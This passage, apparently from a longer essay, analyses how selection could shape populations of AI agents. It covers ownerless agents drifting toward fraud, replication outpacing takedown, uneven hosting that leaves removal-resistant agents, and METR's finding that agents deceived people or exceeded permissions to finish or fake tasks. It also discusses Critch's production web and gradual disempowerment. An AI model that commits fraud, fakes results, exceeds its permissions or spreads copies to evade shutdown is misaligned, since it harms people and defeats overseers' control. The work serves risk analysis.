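When all three conditions hold, the mix of agents shifts over time toward the kinds that spread or last. Retention doesn't require an agent to reproduce, because traits carry over just as well when one company imitates a rival's successful agent. Hendrycks adds that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that software could go through many generations in minutes.

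He cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes. When copies are exact, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, w is how many agents it leaves at the end of a period (including itself, if it is still running), and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much agents with more of the trait tend to leave more agents. The equation has no term for what an agent intends. Suppose 10 agents out of 100 send spam, so z is 1 for those 10 and 0 for the rest. If spammers leave an average of two agents each and the others leave an average of half an agent each, there will be 20 spammers and 45 others. The spammers' share rises from 10% to 31%, even though the population has shrunk.

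Hendrycks calls the traits that selection favors "selfish", meaning that they spread an agent's own information, often at others' expense. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. He says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts as selfish an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Under a definition this broad, selection almost automatically favors selfishness. The substantive question is whether the traits that help an agent last also hurt people.

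Hendrycks argues that agents with fewer scruples will often do better because they have more options. An agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. But the extra options help only if enforcement is weak. Suppose a fraud brings in $100 and carries a 5% chance of losing an account worth $1,000. The expected loss is $50, so agents that commit the fraud will tend to outlast those that don't. If the chance is 15%, the expected loss is $150, and the honest agents do better.

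Selection has produced parasites in software before. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. He started it with one program of 80 instructions. Later, programs of 45 instructions appeared that couldn't copy themselves on their own and used their neighbors' copying code. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), treats Tierra as a real case of selection that no human directs, but points out that such programs have stayed inside sealed simulations.

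### Drift in agents without owners

Hu and Fangting apply this reasoning to agents whose owners have died or disappeared. An owner normally notices when an agent starts to behave differently and corrects it. Without an owner, small changes add up as a provider replaces the underlying model, the agent edits its own code, and its memory fills with material from the internet. Over the years, they argue, the agent's behavior stops matching the owner's objective, and the behavior that remains is whatever covers the agent's running costs.

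The paper supports this with a comparison to feral animals, which develop in new directions rather than simply turning back into their wild ancestors. The harm these animals do comes from being good at surviving, not from a defect. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

Qu and colleagues consider a narrower case, in which an agent's overall goal stays as the developer wrote it, such as earning steady revenue, but its methods might change. An agent that adjusts its tactics according to what earns most may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. It can then refine the tactic after seeing each result, which ordinary malware can't do. It could also hire people online for the physical parts of a crime, such as delivering drugs.

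Learning and selection are different processes. A single agent can learn that fraud is profitable, while selection needs a population in which some agents commit fraud and others don't. The dead woman's trading agent has no copies or rivals of its own kind, so its behavior could drift only through learning. If she had told it to make money without saying how, one might reasonably say that its goal was dangerous all along. Selection is the clearer case of harm without a dangerous goal, because fraud could become more common in the population even if no agent changed its habits.

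Training can limit both processes. Qu and colleagues expect an agent that has learned legal and ethical limits to refuse to commit many profitable crimes, though they don't expect it to do so in every case over years of unsupervised operation.

### Copying against removal

Selection among a fixed group of abandoned agents eventually runs down, because agents keep failing and nothing replaces them. The danger lasts only if new copies appear. Qu and colleagues give the condition for a family of agents to persist as

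λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

where λ(spawn) is the rate at which working copies appear and λ(takedown) is the rate at which people or failures remove them. If both rates are constant, the number of agents after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ(spawn) − λ(takedown)) × t)

Starting from 100 agents, a net growth rate of −2% a day leaves about 17 after 90 days, while +2% gives about 605. The two cases might differ only in that hosting companies remove 7% of the copies each day instead of 3%, with new copies appearing at 5% in both. The companies can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy, by removing copies slightly faster than new ones start.

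After a year at +2%, the formula gives about 148,000 agents, which is much less believable. Every copy has to earn enough to cover its running costs, and copies that do the same work compete for the same customers. If a line of work brings in $17,000 a week and each agent costs $170 a week to run, the work can support at most 100 agents, however quickly they copy themselves. To grow further, the agents would have to find new sources of income, and the ones that did would probably differ from the rest.

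Removing agents can also change which kinds are left. Boudry discusses a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who compare imperfect containment to antibiotics. A drug that kills most but not all bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

The formula shows how this could mislead someone who counts only the total. Suppose 90 of the 100 agents rent servers from companies that act on complaints, and their number shrinks by 2% a day. The other 10 happen to use companies that ignore complaints, and their number grows by 2% a day. The total falls to 60 by about day 55, which looks like progress. By day 90 it has risen to 75, and four-fifths of those agents are hard to remove. By day 180 there are nearly 370, and almost all are hard to remove. Nobody designed the agents to evade removal,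 and none of them had to notice that removal was happening. Counting the agents at each host separately would have revealed the problem in the first week.

### METR's changing assessment

In 2024, METR published an analysis of this danger, which it called "rogue replication". In a later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR describes rogue replication as AI systems being able to get and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to prevent people from shutting those resources down. METR treats this as one of two developments that could come before an AI takeover. The other is AI drastically speeding up AI research.

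For a while, the abilities needed for autonomous replication seemed far off. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while autonomous replication was thought to require completing tasks that last weeks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 2 hours and 40 minutes. METR projected that even on aggressive assumptions OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and called rogue replication very unlikely in that time if the trend held. It also expected agents to do worse outside its tests, where fraud teams and the police would work against them. METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't verified, and OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication.

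That forecast ran only to the spring of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. This fits METR's finding that a rogue deployment inside an AI company could not yet withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

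So agents seem to have improved more at setting up copies than at protecting them from removal. METR considered opponents with strong reasons to act quickly and full access to the machines. An abandoned agent at an obscure hosting company might face only a clerk who handles complaints, though it would probably also have a weaker model.

METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This pattern would be worrying in a population under selection, because a habit of faking results can spread if it helps agents get paid, even if no agent plans beyond its current job.

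### Who does the selecting

The most developed criticism of Hendrycks concerns who decides which AI systems survive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Cattle breeding satisfies Lewontin's three conditions, but farmers choose docile animals to breed, and competition among breeders doesn't make cattle dangerous. AI companies similarly retrain or withdraw models that misbehave, and customers prefer models that do as they are told.

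Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers select for traits like milk and wool, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, whereas companies select AI systems for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This example is less reassuring than he suggests, since a chess program has no information about the people who might switch it off. The three critics also point out that anyone can copy and modify a freely downloadable model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced the many dog breeds.

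This is a good answer to the claim that competition between AI companies must produce selfish systems. It doesn't cover agents with no owner, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. In their abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they accept that superintelligent systems reproducing in the wild without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

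Even when an agent has no owner, the people it deals with may still select for certain behavior. An agent that sells illustrations goes bankrupt if its customers stop buying, so they select for good illustrations and prompt delivery, much as an owner would. A trading agent's counterparties don't care how it behaves as long as it pays. An agent that lives by fraud has victims instead of customers, and they are likely to select for behavior that harms them. An ownerless agent's source of income may therefore be a better guide to how it will drift than the absence of an owner.

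### Little variation, many bankruptcies

Copies of one model may also be too similar for selection to have much effect. Hendrycks himself cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. If a hundred agents use the same model with the same instructions, and the model refuses to commit fraud, there may be no fraudulent agent for selection to favor. Agents that share a model differ mostly in the software around it, including their memory and prompts. Hu and Rong found differences among descendants on Spore.fun, which shows that variation can arise, but not that it would include a profitable crime the model was trained to refuse. Agents that can switch to another model can vary more.

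The argument is weaker if bankruptcy is too common or too random. None of the OpenLife agents covered its running costs, and if every agent goes bankrupt, there are no survivors for selection to act on. Agents can also survive by luck. If a thousand agents each have a 50% chance of getting through any given week, about one will still be running after ten weeks. It may have no useful trait to pass on, in which case its copies would do no better than the agents that failed.

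Hosts, payment firms and model providers can also cut agents off. Qu and colleagues reply that this affects how common such agents are, not whether they can exist, because an agent can spread its servers across countries and hold its money in cryptocurrency. That is a fair point about whether such agents can exist, but the harm depends largely on how many there are, and Qu and colleagues' own condition for persistence depends on the rate at which agents are removed. They argue, however, that even rare agents could matter, as botnets and early malware did. Agents that rent a leading model also depend on the few companies that sell one, and switching to a freely downloadable model usually makes them less capable.

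Boudry thinks the most likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up before every computer is infected, and decades of this have not led to catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt feral ones. The Conficker worm fits his view quite well, because it was nearly impossible to eradicate but people could live with it. The comparison would fail if an agent improved itself much faster than defenders could respond. Boudry considers that very implausible, since parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But those parasites evolve slowly, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to change faster.

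### The production web

In 2021 Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, described how companies could endanger people without any single company or machine being the cause. His stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begin with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that companies let it manage their staff directly. Companies that refuse fall behind, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers at the leading firms.

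The automated firms then start to trade mainly with one another. Mining companies supply materials to construction companies, which build factories for robot makers, which supply the mines. Critch calls this network the "production web". It can run without input from outside companies. Each firm in it aims, roughly, to maximize production in its industry.

People do very well at first. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. But the firms' dealings become too fast to follow, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and less and less of what they make benefits people. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people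 need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air.

Critch tells the story three ways. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow richer, so the stricter countries give in. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce more pushes events in the same direction, no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the one who left hurries to catch up. Similarly, if one firm in the production web were closed, its rivals would take its customers.

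There are many users for most of the story. People lose control while the firms are still serving them generously, and the firms stop serving them only later. Someone watching for systems without users would notice the problem very late.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this concern beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. An employer has to treat workers well enough that they turn up. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

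If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, the second kind of influence fades, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the first to weaken as well. They point out that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes often respond less to their citizens. Each institution could also weaken people's influence over the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. No AI system has to seize power or resist a shutdown for this to happen. Gruetzemacher classes this process as accidental loss of control, in which people might no longer be able to agree on switching the systems off.

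In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the furthest point that such a process could reach: a society with technology far more intricate than ours, in which no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". One way to get there starts with digital copies of human minds competing for work. To save money, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs that feel nothing, until no conscious beings are left. Bostrom presents this as an extreme possibility and doesn't predict it.

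In Critch's production web, people die because machines have used the resources they needed. Bostrom describes a different loss, in which a society might have plenty of everything but no one whose life could go well. This is the clearest case of a system running without users, but it would be a catastrophe only because the people, or the conscious beings who might have replaced them, are gone, not because the machinery keeps running.

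### Why one forgotten agent is different

The forgotten agent also produces something for nobody, but it would not count as a small catastrophe in the literature on whole economies, because it lacks three features of the systems discussed there.

| | Forgotten agent | Production web |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One report a day | Most of industry |
| What people lose if it stops | Nothing | Food, power, medicine and other necessities |
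| Resources it takes from people | A few dollars of computing | Land, water, energy and eventually breathable air |

Dependence affects control most directly. The IT department could stop the forgotten agent without anyone noticing. A government might be able to cut the power to every factory in the production web, but people would go without what the factories make. Gruetzemacher warns that even emergency measures against a dangerous AI system could set off a supply-chain catastrophe if they took down digital infrastructure. Regaining control of the production web could therefore be costly enough to meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, even if every machine in it had a working off switch.

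Scale matters mainly because of resource use. A system that uses 1% of a fixed supply of water, and increases its use by 20% a year, would need the whole supply after about 25 years. If its use stayed at 1%, it could run forever without causing a shortage. Many forgotten agents would waste electricity, but each sends the same report every morning, so their total electricity use grows only when somebody sets up another one.

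### Whether production would continue without demand

The weakest premise in Critch's story is that firms would keep producing after people had stopped benefiting. Firms make steel because someone will pay for it, and the demand for steel ultimately comes from people who want cars and houses. If people can no longer buy anything, it isn't obvious who would pay for the steel.

Trade between firms could replace consumer demand for a time. A steel company can sell to a robot maker and spend the money on robots that make more steel. Economies already devote part of their output to such investment, and they could physically devote nearly all of it. But the firms have owners, and a firm that did what its owners wanted would eventually pay them or make something they could use. If the software managing it detected that the owners were short of water, it would presumably try to get them some. For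 firms to keep trading among themselves while their owners go without, either the software must pursue production for its own sake, which would be a dangerous goal, or something must stop firms from acting on what their owners want.

Critch's explanation is competition, and how convincing it is depends on how much it costs a firm to serve people. Suppose two firms each begin with $100 million and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything, and the second pays a tenth of its earnings to its owners. After 50 years the first has about $11.7 billion and the second about $7.4 billion. The second firm is smaller, but its owners receive 74 times as much each year as they did at the start. If serving people costs a firm only a tenth of its earnings, competition doesn't force it to stop serving them.

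Supervision may slow a firm's growth more than dividends do. If the second firm's board insists on understanding each deal before approving it, and this cuts the firm's return to 5%, the firm has about $900 million after 50 years, or 7% of the two firms' combined capital. Its board would feel strong pressure to stop checking long before then, even if every board would prefer a world in which all of them checked. This is a more plausible way for people to lose control than a sudden indifference to customers. An agreement or law that bound all the firms would remove the penalty for checking.

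Even then, the owners of the slower firm are nine times richer than when they started. They are in danger only if the faster firm can take or ruin what they need, for instance by outbidding them for farmland, polluting their water or ignoring their property rights. So the outcome depends heavily on whether courts and governments still work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Their argument also doesn't depend on production continuing without any human demand, because a few rich owners, or a government that no longer depended on its citizens, could supply all the demand required while everyone else lost their influence.

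Producers can exhaust a resource while they have plenty of customers, so this harm doesn't depend on the weak premise either. In July 1992, Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland after decades of overfishing nearly wiped out the stock, and about 30,000 people lost their work. None of the fishing companies had set out to destroy the cod, and people were still buying the fish.
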